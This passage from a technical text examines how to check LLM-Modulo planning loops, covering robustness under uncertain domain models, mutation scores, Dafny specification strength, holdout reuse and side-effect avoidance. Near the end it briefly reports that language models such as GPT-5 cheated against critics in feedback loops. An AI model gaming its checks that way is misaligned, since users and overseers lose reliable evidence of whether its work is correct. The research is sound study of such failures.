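The calculation assumes that an action whose preconditions don't hold has no effect and that the robot then carries on. Nguyen and colleagues chose this rule so that a backup action, like the handle, can make a plan more robust. VAL instead rejects a plan as soon as a precondition fails. Under that rule, the plan also fails in the first row, so its robustness is 1/2 with equal probabilities and 0.10 with the modeller's estimate. A designer who reports a robustness figure needs to say which rule was used to calculate it.

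In an LLM-Modulo loop, a critic could reject any plan with robustness below, say, 0.9. Checking every completion soon becomes impractical, since 20 marked items give more than a million completions. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that standard counting algorithms can assess robustness without listing them all.

#### Omissions that nobody listed

The measure assumes that the true domain model is one of the completions. In the earlier Blocks World example, the file omits the precondition `(clear ?x)`, and the bad two-step plan picks up the red block while the blue one is still on top. If the modeller has marked `(clear ?x)` as a possible precondition, the bad plan has a robustness of 1/2 and the correct four-step plan has a robustness of 1, so a critic with a threshold of 0.9 would accept only the correct plan.

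If she has forgotten the precondition altogether, the file has no uncertain items and only one completion, so both plans have a robustness of 1. The measure is useful for doubts an expert already has, but a perfect score may only mean that she had no doubts.

### Testing the critics with deliberate errors

A designer can also look for gaps by giving the critics *negative tests*, which are outputs known to be wrong that the critics should reject. A *mutant* is a wrong version made by slightly changing a correct output, such as a plan or program, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants the critics reject.

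The jazz trip has a good plan to start from, with dawn flights, a $270 room near the clubs and a total of $680. The designer might make six changes to it, one at a time:

| Change | Do the four critics reject it? |
|---|---|
| The flight home lands in Boston | Yes |
| The room costs $350, which makes the total $760 | Yes |
| One dinner is at a restaurant that doesn't exist | Yes |
| The room requires a stay of three nights | Yes |
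| The room is 60 km outside the city | No |
| The evenings at the jazz clubs are gone | No |

The critics catch four of the six changes, and the two they miss show which checks are missing. But a designer who had thought of only the first four changes would have given the same critics a perfect score, because a mutation score measures coverage of the errors someone tried, not of the intended requirements.

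#### Coverage metrics in formal verification

Testers rely less on their imagination if they make the changes mechanically. Researchers have done this for decades in model checking, which tests a model of a system against a formal specification. In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi (2001) start with a circuit that satisfies its specification, flip the value of one signal in one state, and check the circuit again. If the circuit no longer satisfies the specification, the specification covers that signal in that state. If it still does, the specification may have left something out.

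The same procedure would work on itineraries. A program could replace the room with every other room in the data, and it would eventually try the one 60 km away, even if no one had thought about location. A person would still have to decide which of the accepted swaps ruin the trip. The program also couldn't test anything the itinerary has no field for, such as the time of the last bus.

A surviving change can point to a fault in the specification or, as Chockler and colleagues note, to a redundant part of the system. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes a system that sends several requests when one would satisfy the specification. If any single request is cancelled, the specification still holds, so the metric counts each request as uncovered, even though together they are the reason the specification holds.

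Adding more tests of the same kind may not increase coverage. In a hardware-design example from *Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement* (2026), random tests exercised about 27% of the design's branches, and raising the number of tests from 150 to 6,000 did not change that.

#### Negative tests for Dafny specifications

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses negative tests to train language models that write Dafny specifications for existing programs, because Dafny's approval doesn't show whether a specification is too weak. To build the tests, *SpecRL* has a language model suggest inputs, runs the program to get the correct outputs, and has the model replace each output with a plausible wrong one. A specification's score is the share of these wrong outputs that it rejects.

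One program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification says that, for a non-empty list, the result is at least as large as every number in it. A stronger one adds that the result must be in the list:

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
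| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Score | | | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The remaining failure shows the designer that neither specification covers empty lists.

In another case, a program searches a list for a name and reports whether it is there. The dataset's reference specification required a match whenever the program answered "yes" but put no condition on "no", and it rejected only two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained to improve on this reference added a rule about the first item in the list and rejected five. Its training gave it no incentive to go further, because it had already beaten the reference. The model trained on negative tests wrote a specification that rejected all eight.

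A critic that rejects everything passes every negative test, so a designer who tests critics on bad plans should also test them on good ones. When Huang and colleagues stopped requiring that the real program satisfy the specification, a small model's score on the negative tests rose from 22% to 29%, but fewer of its specifications verified than before the training.

The tests are cheap, at about $250 for 58,256, but each program had only about 12. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can reject them all and still be inaccurate. The tests also use the program's behaviour as the standard for correctness, so if the program has a bug, its wrong answer counts as correct, and a specification that describes the bug precisely gets full marks.

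### Specifications that allow only one output

For some specifications, a proof can replace the sample of errors. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is strong, their tool calls the program twice on the same input and uses Dafny to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only the specification to reason about each call, so the proof succeeds only if the specification allows a single output for that input.

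The tool tries to prove that a specification is weak by searching for a second program that satisfies it and an input on which the two programs disagree. For example, one program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 also passes verification, even though the original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

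This improves on a plain mutation score, where a mutant can survive because it behaves exactly like the original. An input on which the two behave differently rules out that explanation.

Silva and colleagues produced proofs for all 3,910 programs in their collection, most of them automatically, and found that 85% of the specifications were weak. Existing labels often overstated the specifications' strength. In one of the two benchmarks, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in single-method files were weak. In the other, which people had labelled, the proofs contradicted 20 of 218 labels, and in 19 of those cases the annotators had called a weak specification strong.

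Experts writing specifications for real systems make the same mistake. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose code carried out each request only once, although its specification did not require this. When other researchers disabled the code that filtered out repeated requests, the system still passed verification.

A specification for finding the largest number in a list can sensibly allow only one output, but a good set of critics for planning a weekend in New Orleans should accept many itineraries, because hundreds would please the traveller. A strong specification can also require the wrong output, such as the smallest number when the user wanted the largest.

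Having a second model write the program can expose some errors of that kind, but only if it works independently. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one language model turns eligibility rules into a Dafny specification and another writes the program. The program could pass by calling the first model's formal rule, so the study searches for such calls and doesn't count them as agreement. It also tests the agreed specifications with mutants.

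### Unit tests for model-written search code

Unit tests are the obvious way to check a domain's rules when a language model writes them as code. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026) had language models write two functions for each of five puzzles. The successor function lists the states that one move can lead to, and the goal test checks whether the puzzle is solved. An ordinary search program then uses both functions to solve any problem of that type.

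If the successor function lists only legal moves and the goal test accepts only finished puzzles, every solution the search finds is correct. Cao and colleagues tested both functions on a few examples and sent any failures back to the model. This is a back-prompting loop with unit tests as critics. Most of the models reached 100% accuracy on every puzzle in at least one of five trials.

The unit tests missed an error on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes stones around a maze. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function to check whether a square was free, but it checked only for walls, not stones, so the player could walk into stones and push one stone onto another. The code passed every unit test and the loop stopped, but none of the solutions was correct.

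An additional check that the player and the stones are all on different squares would have caught the error. Cao and colleagues ran checks like this on every move the search generated, whereas a unit test covers only the few states its writer thought of. With the check in place, the same model's best Sokoban code solved 82% of the problems, up from zero. Code could therefore pass both the unit tests and the additional check and still fail on some problems.

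On Blocks World, several models wrote code that did not check that the robot's hand was empty before lifting one block off another. If the hand already held a block, that block vanished. Some problems never led to this situation, so the faulty code solved them correctly, and a designer who tested only on those problems would have missed the error. Later feedback often fixed it.

Cao and colleagues knew the true accuracy because they validated every solution separately, using VAL for Sokoban and Blocks World. They correctly state that passing all the tests can't guarantee soundness, although their conclusion describes the method as "ensuring soundness".

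### What a designer may claim

Each kind of evidence supports its own wording:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| VAL accepts the plan | "Valid under this domain model" |
| Sound critics approve the trip | "Costs at most $700 for flights, room and meals, at the prices in our data" |
| The system restricts what the proposer can choose | "Every room is near the clubs, as long as we use this list of rooms" |
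| A clean audit of 300 accepted plans | "Fewer than 1% of accepted plans are wrong, at 95% confidence, for this model, prompt and round limit" |
| A robustness of 1 | "Works under every variation of the domain model that we listed" |
| A mutation score | "The critics rejected 45 of the 50 errors we tried" |

Calling an output "correct" without qualification requires the unconditional claim to hold, along with every link from the critics' approval to the user's intent. It is never justified to say that the critics cover 90% of the intent, because calculating a percentage would require a complete list of what the user wants, and nobody has one.

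A sceptic could object that nobody can specify intent completely, so no designer can justifiably claim *C* ⊆ *I*. Chockler and colleagues strengthen this objection by noting that a behaviour missing from the specification has probably escaped the designer's attention too, since the designer often wrote the specification. Marking uncertain preconditions and inventing negative tests also depend on the designer's attention.

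The critics can be sound without describing all of *I*, as long as everything they accept lies inside it. A travel company that can't define a good weekend in New Orleans can still inspect twenty hotels within walking distance of the clubs, choose a few reliable flights and restaurants, and have its critics reject everything else. The critics will then reject many trips that customers would have enjoyed, which makes them incomplete but still sound.

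This reply is convincing for narrow tasks but gets weaker as the accepted set grows, because the company then has to vouch for combinations nobody has inspected. If the set is small enough to inspect in full, customers could pick from a list and would hardly need a language model. Even for the inspected hotels, the claim holds only under assumptions that can fail, such as the clubs being open that weekend. For open-ended requests, the statistical claim is usually the strongest one a designer can justify. It requires reviewers who can recognise a bad plan, but nobody needs to have described the plan's fault in advance.

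## Closing gaps: held-out checks, added constraints and human review

If an audit finds a trip with a room 60 km from the jazz clubs, the designer can write a critic for the room's location. She then has to choose between putting it inside the loop, where it helps the proposer find a better room, and keeping it outside to measure how often the system goes wrong on something the proposer gets no feedback about.

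### Held-out checks

A held-out check runs once, on a plan the loop has already accepted, and the proposer never receives the result. If the plan fails, the system returns nothing or sends the plan to a person for review. This is stricter than the approach that had mixed results in the software experiments, which hid a test's contents but still reported pass or fail.

The earlier example with *p* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.02 had a precision ceiling of 72%, so about 28 of every 100 accepted plans were wrong. A held-out check that catches half of those and rejects no correct plans raises precision to 84%. But 14 of every 100 travellers whose plans were accepted before now get no plan, and some of them might have got a good one if the check had been used as a critic in the loop.

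If the system restarts the loop whenever a plan fails the held-out check, the check becomes another hard critic. Every returned plan will have passed it, so a designer who still wants to measure how often the loop's plans fail the check has to record its first verdict on each request.

#### How the check wears out

The designer sees the verdicts, even though the proposer never does. She rewords a prompt, reruns the system on the same 300 held-out requests, and keeps the new wording if fewer trips fail. After enough revisions, she has fitted the system to the peculiarities of those requests.

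In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) bound the risk of a misleading held-out result by counting the bits of information the designer has received about the held-out set. Let β be the chance that the set gives a misleading result for a system chosen without looking at the set. A designer who receives *k* bits could end up with at most 2ᵏ different systems, one for each possible sequence of bits, so the chance of a misleading result for her final system is at most 2ᵏβ.

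In the audit described earlier, a system that fails on 1% of requests has a chance of 0.99ⁿ of passing *n* requests without a failure. About 300 requests bring this below 5%. Each bit the designer learns doubles the bound, and she needs about 69 more requests to halve it again. The cost therefore depends on how much she sees after each run:

| What the designer sees after each run | Bits per run | Requests needed for the same guarantee after ten runs |
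|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole set passed | 1 | About 990 |
| How many requests failed | About 13 | About 9,400 |
| Which requests failed | One per request | No number is enough |

In the last row, each extra request adds ten bits over ten runs, and each of those bits calls for 69 more requests.

These worst-case figures assume that every possible history leads to a different system. But Dwork and colleagues also show the problem in an ordinary way of building a classifier. They generated 10,000 random attributes and assigned labels by chance, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both the training set and the held-out set, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out set.

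Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. If the training and held-out scores are close, it returns only the training score. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result. The analyst can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts the limit on questions that reveal overfitting at roughly the square of the size of the held-out set.

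A second algorithm, SparseValidate, gives yes-or-no answers and stops after a set number of failures. If it stops at the third failure, a designer who gets a twentieth answer has had at most two failures in the previous nineteen runs, so there are 191 possible histories instead of 524,288. This reduces the number of requests she needs from about 1,600 to about 820. SparseValidate suits a team that experiments on other data and uses the held-out set only for confirmation.

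#### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine learning contests, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on hidden data. Under its rule, the organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.05, an entrant can see only about 20 improvements, however many entries she submits.

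For a margin η and *t* submissions, Blum and Hardt show that everything the entrant learns fits into

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4*t*/η) bits

With η = 0.05, this is 285 bits after 100 submissions and 358 after 1,000. If the organiser instead published every exact score on 4,000 hidden cases, each score could carry up to 12 bits, for a total of about 1,200 bits after 100 submissions and 12,000 after 1,000.

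They also describe how an entrant could exploit the exact scores by submitting random guesses, keeping those that happen to score better than chance, and taking a majority vote among them. The vote does well on the cases used for the leaderboard but no better than chance on others. A team that tries fifty rewordings of a prompt and merges the ones with the best held-out scores may unintentionally be doing something similar.

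In practice, overfitting to a held-out set can be slow. Blum and Hardt reran a real photo-quality contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams and found little overfitting even under the organiser's ordinary rules. They suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to see whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule. Separate accounts weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A team of five engineers who each get their own results and share them would require about five times as much data.

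New requests fix this kind of wear, but a check can also lose its value once the designer knows what it tests. If she knows that the held-out check tests the room's location, she will probably mention location in the prompt. This helps travellers, but a pass then shows only that the system handles location well. To learn how the system treats requirements that nobody has thought about, she needs a different kind of check. Kramár and colleagues kept known jailbreaks and ordinary long prompts out of both the training and validation data for their probes for cyberattack requests. The final test therefore included kinds of input that they had not tuned the probes for.

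### Turning failures into new critics

The designer could put the location check inside the loop, for example by requiring every room to be within 2 km of the clubs. Classical planners have a standard form for rules like this. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies plans in which some condition must be false at every step, whereas a goal only has to hold at the end. For the jazz trip, the condition could be "the traveller is in the city after the last bus and her room is outside it". The paper's planner learns during the search which situations inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, so it can abandon them early, whereas a critic in an LLM-Modulo loop can only reject a draft after the proposer has written it.

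The new critic shrinks *C*, the set of accepted outputs, by removing every trip with a distant room, but the rest of the gap remains. For example, none of the jazz trip's critics checks the dates, so the loop could also save money by moving the trip from the weekend to a Tuesday.

Suppose that in each round the loop accepts a good trip with probability 5%, a trip with a distant room with probability 2%, and a midweek trip with probability 1%. Precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. Rejecting trips with distant rooms raises it to 5/6, or 83%. But the proposer still has to save money, so it may propose midweek dates more often. If the probability of accepting a midweek trip rises from 1% to 3%, precision falls back to 62.5%.

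The check Cao and colleagues added to their Sokoban loop worked much better, but code that passed it could still fail on some problems.

#### Critics that reject good plans

Every new critic may also reject some good plans. In the next table, half of the proposer's drafts are good, the critics never accept a bad one, and each added critic wrongly rejects 5% of good drafts, independently of the others:

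| Added critics | Good drafts that pass them all | Average rounds to acceptance, with no limit | Requests with no plan after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 3.3 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 36% | 5.6 | 14% |

A real loop could do worse, because a program that rejects a good plan once will reject it every time. The 2 km rule excludes a room 3 km away on an all-night streetcar line, and if that is the only affordable room, more rounds won't help.

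A designer can limit the damage by keeping a file of plans that travellers liked and testing each new critic on them before adding it to the loop. Where the data allows, the rule should also describe what the traveller needs. For example, "The traveller can get back to her room after midnight for less than $20" would reject the room 60 km away and accept the one on the streetcar line.

### Leaving unmentioned things alone

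Adding critics after failures means somebody has to suffer each failure first. Some planning methods instead default to protecting whatever the user did not mention.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it isn't sure it may change. The agent leaves the uncertain features unchanged until the user gives permission.

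In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It has four routes worth considering:

- The quickest crosses a clean carpet and dirties it.
- Two others go through a closed door after moving a box out of the way, a different box in each case.
- The slowest goes around the boxes and through the same door.

The user has said nothing about the carpet, the boxes or the door. With all of them locked, the robot has no acceptable route, so it has to ask. It first works out which answers could affect its choice. It can ignore a third box and another closed door because no best route involves them. If it asks about the carpet and the door, and the user allows only the door, the slowest route becomes available. The robot could stop there, or ask about the boxes in the hope of finding a faster route.

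Zhang and colleagues limit how many features the robot may ask about, to avoid burdening the user. For each set of questions, the robot finds the answers under which another set would have saved the most time compared with that set. It then chooses the set with the smallest worst-case loss. In a variant where the robot may open doors as long as it closes them again, closing the door takes only one extra step. Permission to leave it open would save little time, so the robot asks about the carpet.

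The method can be slow because, in the worst case, the robot must plan separately for every combination of relevant features, and each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. The robot also has to know exactly what its actions do.

#### Fewer changes or less harm

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes methods for avoiding side effects without asking the user. One looks for a plan that changes as few unmentioned facts as possible. Another looks for the plan that blocks the fewest goals of others who share the environment.

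They test both on a robot truck that leaves oil on every square it touches on its way to a factory. Animals cannot enter an oily square, and the truck can clean up to three squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain.

| Planning method | Unmentioned facts changed | Animal goals blocked | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 17 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
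| Fewest changed facts | 13 | 3 | 21.0 seconds |
| Fewest blocked goals | Not reported | 1 | 38.6 seconds |

The truck that changes the fewest facts leaves less oil but still blocks all three goals, because every square counts equally. On a problem from another domain, minimizing changed facts even blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Minimizing blocked goals is closer to what people care about, but the designer has to list the goals and may forget one, just as she may forget a critic.

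Both methods also depend on what the domain model can express. Klassen and colleagues point out that a planner cannot protect a vase if its model has no way to represent a broken one. Hand-written models often leave such facts out. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for future symbolic planners and calls for algorithms to handle them.

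A trip has no existing state to preserve, because the traveller has no room in New Orleans until the system books one. An LLM-Modulo designer could use the first draft as the baseline instead. In round 4 of the jazz example, a program comparing the new draft with the first could detect that the room is no longer near the clubs and ask the traveller whether that is acceptable. She would say no, and the proposer might then try the dawn flights. That change would prompt another question, so the designer would need to limit questions, as Zhang and colleagues do.

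### Human review

Asking the traveller during the loop brings back a person whom the LLM-Modulo design deliberately leaves out. Besides the reviews once per domain and once per problem that Kambhampati and colleagues propose, a designer could have someone read each accepted plan. For 1,000 requests that take four drafts each, the options compare as follows:

| When people review | Readings | A fault they can catch | A fault they may miss |
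|---|---|---|---|
| Once per domain | 1, but a long one | The critics ignore taxi fares | This traveller doesn't drive |
| Once per problem | 1,000 | The request omits that she doesn't drive | The loop later picks a distant room |
| Once per accepted plan | At most 1,000 | The room is 60 km from the clubs | The last bus leaves at seven, which the plan doesn't mention |
| Every draft | 4,000 | The same faults, as they arise | The same omissions |

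Reading accepted plans has an advantage over the two earlier reviews, because people often recognise a bad plan they would not have thought to rule out.

Keeping people out of the inner loop saves their time and avoids the Clever Hans effect, in which they unknowingly steer the model. These benefits are smaller when people review only accepted plans. They read one plan per request instead of four, and they can't steer the model by only accepting or rejecting the finished plan, unless the system tries again after a rejection.

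If her objections do go back to the proposer, the system's results are no longer evidence of what the model can do by itself. This matters to a researcher, but not to a traveller who just wants a good weekend. Kambhampati and colleagues mention human critics in their comparison with NASA mission planning, so their design allows human judgement in at least some places.

#### Reading only some of the plans

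If reviewing even one plan per request is too much work, reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful plans. Kramár and colleagues did something similar with two automatic classifiers. They accepted a cheap probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

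Hard critics give no such score. A bad plan in the gap passes them just as a good one does, so the designer needs another way to identify suspect plans. An obvious one is the round in which a plan was accepted. In the earlier example with 1,000 easy and hard tasks, reviewers who read only the 133 answers accepted in round 4 or later, 22% of all accepted answers, would see 61 of the 99 errors.

Someone who knows what the plan is meant to achieve should review it. For a trip, that is usually the traveller. She can judge only what the plan shows, so it should include facts that no critic uses, such as the distance to the clubs and the time of the last bus.

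### Giving up after a fixed number of rounds

The loop can also stop and return nothing, as it did on most of the Mystery Blocks World problems when VAL was the critic.

When the critics are imperfect, the limit on rounds also determines how many wrong answers they accept. In the example with 1,000 tasks, stopping after three rounds gives 440 correct answers and 38 wrong ones. Seven more rounds add 72 correct answers and 61 wrong ones.

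The proposer can also stop and ask for human help. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 this option, its cheating fell sharply, which is one of the larger measured effects of any remedy inside a feedback loop. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

An LLM-Modulo system that gives up after ten rounds should tell the user only that it found no plan, not that none exists, because the language model may never have proposed the right one. A method that searches exhaustively can sometimes prove that there is no solution. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents a method that aims to ask the user about as few side effects as possible before the agent either finds a safe course of action or proves that there is none.

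The critics' last feedback is still useful to someone who gets no plan. The jazz lover could learn that the draft near the clubs that came closest to passing costs $770, and decide whether to spend another $70 or fly at dawn.
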